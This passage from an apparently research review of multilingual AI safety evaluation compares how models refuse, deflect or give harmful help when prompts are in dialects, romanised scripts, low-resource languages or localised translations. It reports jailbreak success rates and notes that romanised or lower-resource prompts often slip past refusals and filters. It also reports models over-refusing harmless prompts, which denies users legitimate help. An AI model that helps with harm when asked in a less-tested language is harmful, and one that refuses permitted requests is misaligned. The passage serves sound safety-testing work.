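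Pooling the varieties hides results like these. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 harmful prompts written by native speakers in standard Arabic and five dialects. Unsafe response rates ran from 0.2 percent for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini, though the automated grader tended to miss unsafe responses. The paper does not report these rates by dialect. If the sample had the same make-up as the full dataset, about half of the prompts were in standard Arabic and fewer than 50 were in Moroccan. Five unsafe responses would give a model an overall rate of 1 percent, but its rate in Moroccan Arabic would be above 10 percent if all five were to Moroccan prompts.

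Developers also pool language varieties. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, tests refusal on 1,254 harmful prompts that native speakers wrote in standard Arabic and several dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that the collection does not record which variety each prompt is in, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for any dialect.

As with Nigerian Pidgin, an evaluator should not assume that English results cover Singlish. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave six models hateful statements in five languages and counted how often the models replied with hateful content. Qwen2.5 did so in 2.4 percent of replies in Singlish but in none in English, Chinese or Tamil. SeaLLM, which its developers tuned for Southeast Asian languages, went from 2.9 percent in English to 8.8 percent in Singlish. For the other four models, the difference between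 English and Singlish was under half a percentage point. These are small models from 2024, or in one case a developer's budget model, and the number of statements differed between languages. Still, Qwen2.5's worst result was in Singlish, the variety most like English.

### The same words in Latin letters

Romanised writing is common in much of South Asia. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of medical triage in Indian languages, reports that 56 percent of messages to one maternal-health organisation, which serves 41 million patients, were romanised. A safety test that used only native scripts would leave out more than half of those messages.

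*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 1,351 Bengali (also called Bangla) prompts in Bengali script and in Latin letters. On average, appropriate responses fell from 78.3 percent in Bengali script to 68.0 percent in Latin letters. About a quarter of the prompts were merely offensive and called for a useful answer, so a model that failed to understand them could be marked down for a harmless response. Command A+ had the largest fall, from 79 to 59 percent, mostly on the offensive prompts.

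The results for the most serious requests, which the model was expected to refuse, are closer to a harmless response rate. On these requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 93 to 82 percent and GPT-4.1 mini from 68 to 52 percent. So the script affected safety as well as comprehension, at least for these models. A translation model produced the romanised text, and real users' spelling varies more.

Script also affects filters. In the same study, the filter PolyGuard let through 33 percent of unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 60 percent in Latin letters, while Llama Guard 3 let through 57 percent and 52 percent. A model and its filter can therefore be weak in different scripts, so the coverage list should specify which of the two the evaluator tested.

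*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models in Hindi and Arabic, with 200 harmful requests per script. When the requests were written in Latin letters, average refusal rates fell from 93 to 25 percent for Arabic and from 93 to 32 percent for Hindi. Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. No model gave specific harmful content in more than 4.5 percent of its responses to either romanised form, about the same as the maximum in native scripts. The Hindi version follows a formal transliteration scheme that few people use in everyday messages, and the largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how a frontier model handles ordinary romanised Hindi.

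### Choosing the languages

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). This July brief from an industry body for frontier developers concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, but its advice on coverage applies more widely. It proposes three tiers: full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for a second set, and a minimum safety check for low-resource languages. It also recommends reporting separate results for each language, and for each dialect or script where relevant, instead of a single overall score.

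According to the Frontier Model Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise a need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Under this general wording, each developer can choose which languages to cover, so its reasons for choosing them matter.

The first part of a workable three-part rule is to rank languages by how many people use the model in them, counting dialects and scripts separately where usage data allow. The number of native speakers is a poor substitute, because many people write to a model in a second language. Usage matters because it largely determines how much harm a given unsafe response rate does. In a hypothetical month, 100,000 harmful requests in Hindi at a rate of 1 percent would produce 1,000 harmful answers, while 2,000 in Yoruba at 20 percent would produce 400.

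The second step is to add languages where the model is likely to be weak, even if few people use them. Someone who wants harmful help can choose any language, so the Forum advises broader coverage in adversarial tests than in ordinary ones. Signs of weakness include little safety training in the language and poor results from earlier models. Varieties close to a major language also belong in this group, since a model may understand them well but refuse harmful requests less often.

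Third, the evaluator should check whether native speakers are available to review the prompts and grade the responses. Anyanwu and colleagues had so few qualified people for Yoruba that they relied on corrected machine translation and two annotators per language. Reviewers for weapons or cyber risks also need technical expertise, so even fewer people qualify. An evaluator who lacks reviewers can reasonably postpone a language but should say so in the report, because the languages with the fewest reviewers are often those where safety weaknesses are most likely.

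The published results should state the reason for each choice, including the omissions. For an invented model with users in India and Nigeria, the list might look like this:

| Language, variety and script | Reason for the choice | Native reviewers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | Most users after English | 4 | Tested |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Over half of Hindi messages | 4 | Tested |
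| Nigerian Pidgin | Many users; earlier models less safe than in English | 2 | Tested |
| Yoruba | Earlier models rarely refused | 2 | Tested |
| Igbo | High rate in another developer's model | 0 | Postponed until reviewers are available |

This developer could publish an unsafe response rate for each of the first four rows, but it could not describe the model as safe in "Nigerian languages".

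## Refusal, harmful help and failure to understand

A "safe" label means only that a response gave no harmful help. The model may have recognised a harmful request and refused it, or it may have misunderstood the language and replied about something else. Both responses lower the unsafe response rate equally, but only the first is evidence that safety training worked.

### Four outcomes behind two labels

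Suppose a user asks in Kannada, a language of southern India, for a convincing phishing email. The response could be any of these:

- an informed refusal, in which the model understands the request and declines it
- a harmless answer without a refusal, such as advice on how to spot phishing
- harmful help, such as a draft of the email
- an irrelevant or garbled reply

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the last outcome. A model given this request in Kannada replied that Kannada is a Dravidian language and that the state of Karnataka is known for its silk and sandalwood.

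In this invented example, two models each respond to the same 200 harmful prompts in one language.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Informed refusal | 190 (95%) | 50 (25%) |
| Harmless answer without refusal | 0 | 20 (10%) |
| Harmful help | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Irrelevant or garbled reply | 0 | 120 (60%) |

Both models have an unsafe response rate of 5 percent and a harmless response rate of 95 percent. But Model B understood only 80 of the 200 prompts, and it gave harmful help with 10 of those 80, or 12.5 percent. If a later version understood all 200 and was just as likely to give harmful help with a prompt it understood, its unsafe response rate would rise to 12.5 percent.

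### Similar harm, fewer refusals

As the Yoruba results suggested, poor comprehension can lower a model's unsafe response rate even as weaker refusal raises it. The published rate combines both effects, so it can be nearly the same in two languages even when the model's comprehension and refusal differ greatly between them.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 16 models. It classified responses as "jailbroken", "refused" or "deflected", where deflected responses were evasive, incomplete or irrelevant. Without any added attack technique, the average unsafe response rate was 15.8 percent in English and 17.2 percent across six African languages. Refusals fell from 78 percent in English to 63 percent in the African languages, while deflections rose from 6 to 20 percent.

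An automated grader produced those figures. Native speakers also labelled the responses of five models to the same 50 prompts in each African language, with three people judging every response.

| Language | Refused | Harmful help | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
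| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Amharic had the lowest unsafe response rate of the six languages, but the models also refused least often in Amharic.

Better comprehension can turn deflections into harmful help. On locally written prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from 50 percent for Grok 3 to 27 percent for Grok 4.3, while harmful help rose from 13 to 18 percent. But when Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the prompts, deflections became less common and the average unsafe response rate also fell slightly for all six models in their main comparison. The 12.5 percent projected for Model B is therefore only a possibility to test for.

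The two effects can also raise the rate of harmful responses in some models and lower it in others. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured harmful responses after models had fetched a web page that directly assisted with the request, so all the rates are high. Between English and four lower-resource languages, the average rate fell from 64 to 53 percent for four small open models but rose from 47 to 61 percent for four closed models. The small models' rate fell mainly on requests they did not understand.

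In an audit of harmless-looking replies that the same small models gave when told to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40 percent were classed as genuine refusals. In about half, the model either gave no usable answer or declined, citing difficulty with the language. A program that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" could easily count replies that cite language difficulty as safety refusals.

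### Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sorted responses by hand into harmful, safe, and unrelated or nonsensical. When they sent single translated prompts from MultiJail, the proportions of the three types differed significantly between languages (p < 0.001). When they merged the safe and unrelated types, the difference between languages in the proportion of harmful responses was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

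They conclude that language affects whether a reply makes sense but not whether it is harmful. The claim about harm is too strong. Only 47 prompts passed their translation quality check, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and every model had its lowest harmful response rate in English. Still, the two tests show how much information a safe-or-unsafe label can discard.

In a second test with longer adversarial conversations, the average harmful response rates were 46 percent in isiXhosa and 49 percent in isiZulu, compared with 73 percent in English. The isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations also had more unrelated and nonsensical replies. Native speakers then corrected the machine translations and conducted the conversations themselves, and the rates rose to 58 and 62 percent.

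The paper is inconsistent about the size of these increases. Its results give 12.3 percentage points for isiXhosa and 12.7 for isiZulu, which match the underlying rates and are the better figures to use. Its conclusion gives 28.6 and 30.6 percent, which match neither the differences in points nor the relative increases (about 27 and 26 percent).

The human test can't show how much of the increases came from better translation, which is the cause Marx and Dunaiski give. The English rate also rose, by 15.3 points, when people took over from the automated process, even though the English prompts needed no translation. Individual skill mattered too, since different isiZulu speakers achieved rates from 29 to 79 percent.

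They also found that harmful response rates were higher in languages with better machine translation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. This may mean that poor translation lowers the rate, but machine translation also tends to be worst in the languages that models understand least. A low rate in isiXhosa could come from a garbled prompt, which is the evaluator's fault, or from a model that can't follow a well-written one. Neither would be evidence of stronger safety training.

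### When refusal and harm rates part company

Shukla and colleagues tested three small and mid-sized open models on 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages. For each response, an automated grader judged separately whether the model refused and whether it produced something harmful. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Language | Refusal rate | Unsafe response rate | Neither |
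|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The "neither" column is a minimum, because a response that refuses and then helps anyway would count in both of the other columns.

Hindi had both more refusals and more harmful responses than English, though the small difference in harmful responses could be due to chance. That difference is clearer in Marathi, where the models refused about as often as in English but gave more than twice as many harmful responses. Marathi and Assamese had almost the same unsafe response rate, but their refusal rates differed by 11 points.

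Shukla and colleagues found that 56 percent of responses in English were neither refused nor harmful, the same share as in Gujarati and higher than in Hindi or Marathi. These figures contradict their claim that the share was much smaller in English and grew in Indian languages, which they treat as a breakdown of safety. They also report that half of the prompts, those about everyday harms, mostly drew hallucinated or off-target responses, so the large "neither" share may have more to do with those prompts than with language.

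### What XL-SafetyBench separates

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal and failure to engage separately. It has 5,500 cases for ten country-language pairs, including Hindi in India, Turkish in Türkiye and Arabic in the United Arab Emirates. Of these, 4,500 are adversarial prompts about harms relevant to each country. The other 1,000 test whether models notice cultural taboos, not whether they refuse harmful requests.

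For each adversarial prompt, an automated grader judges whether the response is harmful, whether it fails to withhold harmful information, whether it addresses the malicious request and whether it contains a risk specific to the country. These judgements place the response in one of five classes, three of which are unsafe and count towards the attack success rate. The two safe classes are "ideal safe", for responses that recognise the harmful intent, and "neutral safe", for responses that are irrelevant or incoherent.

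The ten frontier models had neutral-safe rates close to zero, so failure to understand explains almost none of their results. Their attack success rates ranged from 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 47.1 percent. All ten languages tested have a fair amount of training text, so these results do not show that the same models would understand prompts in Igbo or Amharic.

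The high rates partly reflect how the researchers selected the prompts. They kept only adversarial prompts that had worked against one of three older or smaller models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. The test may therefore be harder for newer models from OpenAI and Google than for other companies' models.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages. Seven had attack success rates below 35 percent, which might look reassuring compared with GPT-5.4's.

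| Model | Language | Attack success | Neutral safe | Ideal safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru-2B | Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Teuken-7B | German | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| SOLAR-100B | Korean | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Iberian-7B | Spanish | 32.9% | 27.1% | 40.0% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

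The two Hindi models show why the extra class is useful. Param2 has the lower attack success rate, but it gave an ideal-safe response to only 3 percent of the prompts, compared with 64 percent for Sarvam. CroissantLLM and Kumru also scored slightly below chance on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which supports the view that they could give little help, whether harmful or harmless.

Across all 27 models, those with lower attack success tended to have higher neutral-safe rates (r = −0.81). Some of that correlation is automatic because a response can't be in both classes, so the individual models in the table are better evidence.

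The scheme has no class for a harmless answer without a refusal, so advice on avoiding a scam could count as "ideal safe" even if the model never refused. The native speakers who checked the grader labelled responses only as safe or unsafe. Their check therefore supports the attack success rates, but not the split between "ideal safe" and "neutral safe", and the finding about local models depends on that split.

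### Partial help and severity

A model may refuse at first and then reveal a useful detail, or give general guidance that partly helps with a harmful request. Choi and colleagues classify such responses as "soft unsafe" and count them as unsafe.

A severity scale also records how serious the help was. In the tool-calling study, a grader scores each response from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or above count as harmful. Changing the threshold can change the gap between languages as well as the rate of harmful responses in each, as in this invented set of 200 responses per language.

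| | English | Language B | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 or more | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 15 points |
| Score of 3 or more | 12 (6%) | 36 (18%) | 12 points |
| Score of 4 or more | 6 (3%) | 10 (5%) | 2 points |

Here the model gives much more partial help in language B, but only slightly more serious help. An evaluator who counts partial help as unsafe could therefore report a large gap between the languages, while one who counts only serious help could report almost none. Publishing the number of responses at each score would let readers see why the results differ. An average score could be the same for a model that often gives vague hints and one that occasionally gives complete instructions, so it would not explain the difference.

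A model with a poor command of a language may try to help with a harmful request but give instructions that are wrong or hard to follow. Such a response is less dangerous than a correct one, but it isn't a refusal, and a more capable model that refused no more often would give usable help. A grader should therefore record it as a low-severity attempt to help, not as irrelevant.

### Harmless twin prompts

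Model B's 12.5 percent suggests calculating the unsafe response rate only on the prompts that a model understood, but those prompts differ from one language to another. In a language the model handles poorly, they are probably the simpler ones, and simple requests may be easier or harder to refuse than complicated ones.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses this calculation only as a check on its main results. The researchers asked Gemini to restate what each prompt requested, and it recovered the full content of 70 percent of them. Limiting the analysis to prompts it had understood changed the Spanish estimate from 5.3 points to 4.6 and the Chinese estimate from 5.3 to 6.0, which is reassuring about the main results.

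A better test uses harmless twins, which are prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and wording but ask for something acceptable. TukaBench, for instance, pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with one for a guide to getting an edge in them. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly declines.

Over-refusal denies users legitimate help and makes a low unsafe response rate harder to interpret. A model that refuses every request in Yoruba has an unsafe response rate of zero in that language, even though it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A single stock refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request, but a much higher refusal rate for harmful prompts than for matched harmless prompts does.

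The next table compares how often four models that Akinode and colleagues tested refused 100 harmful prompts and 100 matching harmless ones. The refusal rates for harmful prompts are 100% minus the rates of harmful and deflected responses.

| Model | English: harmful | English: harmless | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 46% | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 72% | 79% | 59% |
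| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100% | 48% | 53% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 41% | 20% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well in Yoruba as in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones by 57 percentage points in English but by only 5 points in Yoruba, and the 5-point difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 1 percent of the harmful prompts in English and 8 percent in Yoruba, but it also refused most of the harmless prompts in both languages.

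The over-refusal rates look too high to be accurate. The paper's grading instructions describe the user's prompt as a harmful request, which may have led the grader to misclassify some responses to harmless prompts. Comparisons between languages are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided that the grader made similar errors in each language.

Harmless prompts also give a clearer measure of comprehension, because there is little reason to avoid answering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 12 percent of the harmless prompts in English and 46 percent in Yoruba, so poor comprehension probably explains many of its deflections of harmful prompts too.

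*SpeechJBB* (2026) uses the same reasoning to rule out misunderstanding as the cause of a rise in harmful help. It compares spoken prompts in one language with spoken prompts that mix two. For harmless requests, mixing languages reduced compliance from 71 to 56 percent and raised deflections from 5 to 17 percent, so the models understood less. Poorer comprehension alone should have reduced harmful help, but harmful help rose from 16 to 21 percent. Weaker refusal must therefore have outweighed the loss of comprehension.

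### A recommended set of labels

An evaluator can capture these differences with six labels.

| Label | What it covers | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Full harmful help | A usable answer to most or all of the harmful request | Yes |
| Partial harmful help | Some useful information, or a faulty attempt to help, even after a refusal | Yes, with its share shown separately |
| Refusal | Declines because of the content, or without giving a reason | No |
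| Harmless answer | Addresses the request without helping with the harm | No |
| Failure to understand | An irrelevant or garbled reply, or one that cites difficulty with the language | No |
| No response | A filter block, an error or an empty reply | No, with its share shown separately |

The last label matters because leaving out missing responses can change a rate considerably. Choi and colleagues excluded 100 of CroissantLLM's 450 responses, nearly all because the prompts were too long for the model. The attack success rate for the remaining 350 was 8 percent. Counting all 100 excluded responses as unsafe would raise it to about 28 percent.

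Graders should first decide whether the response contains anything that helps with the harm. If it does, they choose between full and partial help and stop there. Otherwise, they decide whether the model declined and, if not, whether it addressed the request. The same labels work for harmless twins, except that a useful answer counts as a success and a refusal as over-refusal.

One objection to using more labels is that they give graders more ways to disagree. With only two labels, at least two of three graders must agree. In TukaBench, the three native speakers each chose a different label for 5.7 percent of the 1,500 responses, and for 14.4 percent of those in Amharic.

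Extra labels do not necessarily make the unsafe response rate less reliable. Suppose two graders choose the same label for 156 of 200 responses, or 78 percent, and 32 of their 44 disagreements are between labels that all count as safe. They still agree on whether the response is unsafe in 188 cases, or 94 percent. Merging labels after grading can raise percentage agreement but cannot lower it. Anyanwu and colleagues instead had annotators score harm and comprehension as separate yes-or-no questions.

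Distinguishing refusals from failures to understand takes graders' time and gives weaker figures for each kind of safe response. Those figures may be least reliable in languages like Amharic, where the distinction matters most. If graders can't agree on it, the evaluator can publish the two as a combined share, state the level of agreement, and still report the unsafe response rate separately.

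## Translated, localised and natively written prompts

An evaluator with English prompts can test another language by machine-translating the prompts, hiring translators, adapting the requests to a local setting, or asking native speakers to write new ones. The choice can change a model's measured unsafe response rate, and sometimes whether the model looks safer or less safe than in English.

### Four ways to write a prompt in another language

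| Method | What stays the same | What can go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The scenario | The program may soften, garble or change the request | Very low |
| Professional translation | The scenario and, if the translator is careful, the intent | The request may mention institutions that few local users would ask about | Skilled work on every prompt |
| Localisation | The type of harm | The local equivalent may be more or less sensitive than the original | Two to three times as much work as translation |
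| Native authorship | Nothing, since there is no English original | The evaluator has no matched English prompt for comparison | Depends on finding writers who know both the language and the harms |

Studies often combine these methods. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated English prompts into four African languages with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. The same speakers then reworded each prompt the way people in their community would ask it.

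ROK-FORTRESS, the Korean and English benchmark by Lee and colleagues, gives time estimates for localisation. Translating one task (a harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and the grading questions) typically took 10 to 25 minutes, or 30 to 60 minutes if the task also needed Korean institutions and places. The total for all 1,235 tasks is 430 to 905 hours of skilled work for one language, which helps explain why studies of 60 or 78 languages rely on machine translation.

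### How a request changes in translation

The table shows some possible Korean versions, translated back into English, of a mild invented request, "How do I dodge the subway fare without getting caught?"

| Version | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Machine translation, intent weakened | How do I avoid subway charges without any trouble? |
| Machine translation, intent lost | How do I avoid getting caught in the subway gate? |
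| Machine translation, intent strengthened | How do I defraud the subway company? |
| Professional translation | How do I ride the subway without paying and not get caught? |
| Localised | How do I ride the Seoul subway without paying and not get caught? |
| Written by a Korean speaker | Can I ride on my grandfather's free senior pass? |

If a Korean translation weakens a request for help with fare-dodging, a model could answer with advice on discount tickets. A grader would rightly label that response safe, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how the model handles fare-dodging requests in Korean. If translation weakened 20 of 200 prompts in this way, and the model would have given harmful help with half of the originals, the unsafe response rate would fall by 5 percentage points through translation alone. A translation that strengthens the request with a word like "defraud" could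 also lower the rate, because it makes the request easier to recognise as harmful.

The last version concerns misuse that depends on a local rule letting people aged 65 and over ride the Seoul subway free. A translator working from the English list would never produce it. It has no natural English counterpart in a city without free travel for older people, so it can reveal a failure but can't be used to measure a gap between languages.

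### Separating language from setting

Localised prompts usually differ from their English originals in both language and setting, so a change in the unsafe response rate could come from either. ROK-FORTRESS separates the two. Of its 1,235 tasks, 565 mention no particular country, and Lee and colleagues tested these in English and Korean. The other 670 refer to specific places, institutions or events, and each has four versions. For the subway request, the four would be:

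| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Boston subway, in English | Seoul subway, in English |
| **Korean** | Boston subway, in Korean | Seoul subway, in Korean |

The real tasks are far more serious, covering weapons, political violence, crime and the leaking of military or infrastructure secrets. Nearly all the prompts are adversarial. Professional red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) wrote 496 of them, and the other 739 came from an earlier English benchmark. Native Korean speakers translated and localised the prompts without AI tools.

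The main result is a risk score, which differs from an unsafe response rate. Each task has one to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the response, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores the weight of the questions answered "yes" as a percentage of the total weight. If the weights add up to 12, a response with two harmful details weighted 3 and 1 scores 33. A lower average score can therefore mean fewer harmful responses, or less harmful detail in each.

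The two effects are simple differences:

language effect = risk score in English − risk score in Korean

context effect = risk score with a US setting − risk score with a Korean setting

The language effect uses the 565 tasks without a country. The context effect uses the other 670 and averages the results for the two languages. A positive language effect means a model gave less harmful help in Korean, so its sign is the opposite of the language gap's.

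Across 14 models, the language effect averaged 10.2 points and the context effect 4.5. Both were positive in all four areas of harm, and the pattern held for most individual models.

| Change | Models whose risk score fell |
|---|---|
| English to Korean, no particular country | 12 of 14 |
| English to Korean, US setting | 13 of 14 |
| English to Korean, Korean setting | 12 of 14 |
| US to Korean setting, in English | 14 of 14 |
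| US to Korean setting, in Korean | 11 of 14 |

Qwen 3 was an exception in all three language comparisons, and Gemini 3 Pro in two. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language effect, at 28 points.

The effects of language and setting are not always additive. For K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, two models built in Korea, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller in a Korean setting than in a US one. An evaluator who only translated the US prompts would have overestimated how much safer these models are for Korean users asking about Korea.

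Many individual responses changed in the opposite direction to the averages. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model refused a prompt in one language but complied in the other. In about a third of them, the model refused in English and complied in Korean. Changing a prompt's setting also had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, while Llama 4 refused a question about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered one about smuggling from China to Korea. Testing in Korean is therefore still necessary even when the average is lower in Korean.

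### The same requests without the disguise

Lee and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to reduce each adversarial prompt to a direct request of one or two sentences, and human reviewers checked these requests. The models complied with them 9.6 percent of the time on average, and the mean language effect shrank to 0.9 points.

That mean combines opposite results. The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. Five general-purpose open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3) complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Of the four models built in Korea, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two hardly changed. Without the four Korean-built models, the mean language effect would be about −0.8 points, or slightly more compliance in Korean.

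The drop from 10.2 points to 0.9 is hard to interpret because the first figure is a difference in risk scores and the second is a difference in compliance, which includes any answer that addresses the request, even a safe one. Compliance was also so low that it could hardly have fallen by 10 points. The reversal for open models is more informative, since neither problem would produce it.

Gemini simplified the English and Korean versions separately, and the reviewers' checklist did not require the two to match, so small differences between a model's English and Korean results may come from the wording.

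### Two explanations for the lower Korean scores

Lee and colleagues suggest that the adversarial prompts lost some of their effectiveness in translation. The red-teamers had refined them over many attempts against models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the prompts' success may depend on details of wording that a translator can't preserve.

If this were the whole explanation, the language effect would disappear on direct requests, which have no such wording to lose. For open models the effect reversed, from 13.7 points on adversarial prompts to −6.0 on direct ones, but for closed models it stayed about the same, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. Tuning should also produce the largest falls in models from the four developers whose models the red-teamers used, yet Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall and Gemini 3 Pro had none. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a prompt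 tuned on one model may work on others too.

A better test would reword the adversarial prompts in English. If the risk score fell as much as it did in Korean, the cause would be the rewording, not the language. Neuwinger and colleagues made a similar comparison with other prompts, most of them adversarial, and found that rewording them in English changed the unsafe response rates of seven open models by between −0.1 and +3.6 points. Rewording alone therefore does not always weaken an adversarial prompt, although nobody had tuned these prompts on the models tested.

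The other explanation is that Korean itself makes models more cautious. If so, they should refuse even harmless requests more often in Korean than in English. The next table shows how much refusal rates rose from English to Korean, in percentage points.

| | Adversarial prompts | Direct requests | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | +4.7 | +4.5 | +4.3 |
| Open models | +3.3 | −6.0 | +1.3 |

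In the first row, closed models refused about 4.5 more prompts in every hundred in Korean, whether or not the prompt was harmful. Their over-refusal rate rose from 7.0 to 11.3 percent. This looks like general caution rather than better recognition of harm in Korean, and it disadvantages Korean users. The columns cover slightly different sets of tasks, and the direct-request figure for open models excludes those built in Korea.

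More frequent refusals can't explain most of the fall in open models' scores. Their refusals of adversarial prompts rose by only 3.3 points, so even if each extra refusal had replaced an answer with the maximum risk score, refusals would account for about 3.3 of the 13.7 points. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, the average language effect across the 14 models was still 9.9 points. The answers that models gave in Korean contained less harmful detail.

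Neither explanation fully accounts for this. Tuned wording might draw out more detail in English, but the models may also write less detailed or less accurate answers in Korean. The Korean answers had about half as many characters as the English ones, although Korean fits more into each character and the Korean answers were longer in tokens. An evaluator could test whether the models write worse answers in Korean by asking for equally detailed answers to harmless technical questions in both languages.

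The evidence therefore supports caution as the main cause for closed models on direct requests. For open models, the loss of tuned wording, perhaps along with weaker Korean answers, fits the results better. These findings may not extend to other kinds of harm, even in Korean. *CAGE*, which Lee and colleagues cite, covered broader categories with model-written prompts and found that Korean-adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations.

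### Localising prompts with templates

ROK-FORTRESS took hundreds of hours of human work for one language. Neuwinger and colleagues automated localisation to cover 60 languages. Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the researchers first had a model replace the harmful terms with labelled gaps, such as one for a type of group or substance. The model translated the resulting template and then filled the gaps, either with generic terms or with real local names from a list it had written for each language. Other models checked the results.

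Eight open models were tested on prompts from two public English collections, HarmBench (mostly direct requests) and WildGuard (mostly adversarial prompts). The table gives average unsafe response rates outside English, in percent.

| Model | HarmBench: translated | HarmBench: localised | WildGuard: translated | WildGuard: localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
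| Apertus v1.5 8B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.7 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 13.0 | 6.0 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

Whether localisation raises or lowers the unsafe response rate depends on both the model and the prompts. On HarmBench, it raised the rate for Apertus 8B in 39 of 58 languages. It lowered the rate in most languages for the other models compared, including Apertus 70B, whose rate fell in 54 of the 58. On WildGuard, even Apertus 8B had a lower rate on localised prompts.

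These differences do not measure the effect of localisation alone. Only 27 to 28 percent of the templates had a gap that a local name could sensibly fill, while the translated averages appear to cover all the templates. The requests that suit local names may be easier for models to refuse.

A smaller experiment in 12 languages compared the same requests in both forms. When only the names changed, the rate of harmful help rose from 11.2 to 13.1 percent for Apertus 8B and fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent for Olmo. When the model could also reword the prompt around the local name, the rate was 13.9 percent for Apertus 8B and 14.4 percent for Olmo. Localisation had little effect on how often Olmo gave harmful help once the requests matched.

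The same experiment suggests that localisation may change which requests succeed. Of the requests that drew harmful help in either form, fewer than half did so in both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local names expose failures that translation misses. But the results for two sets of generic terms might differ almost as much. In their main test, most unsafe responses came from templates that succeeded with some terms and failed with others. For Apertus 70B, 12 percent of HarmBench templates drew an unsafe response when tried with one set of terms, and 30 percent did when tried with every set. Some of the failures credited to local names may therefore come from trying the request a second time.

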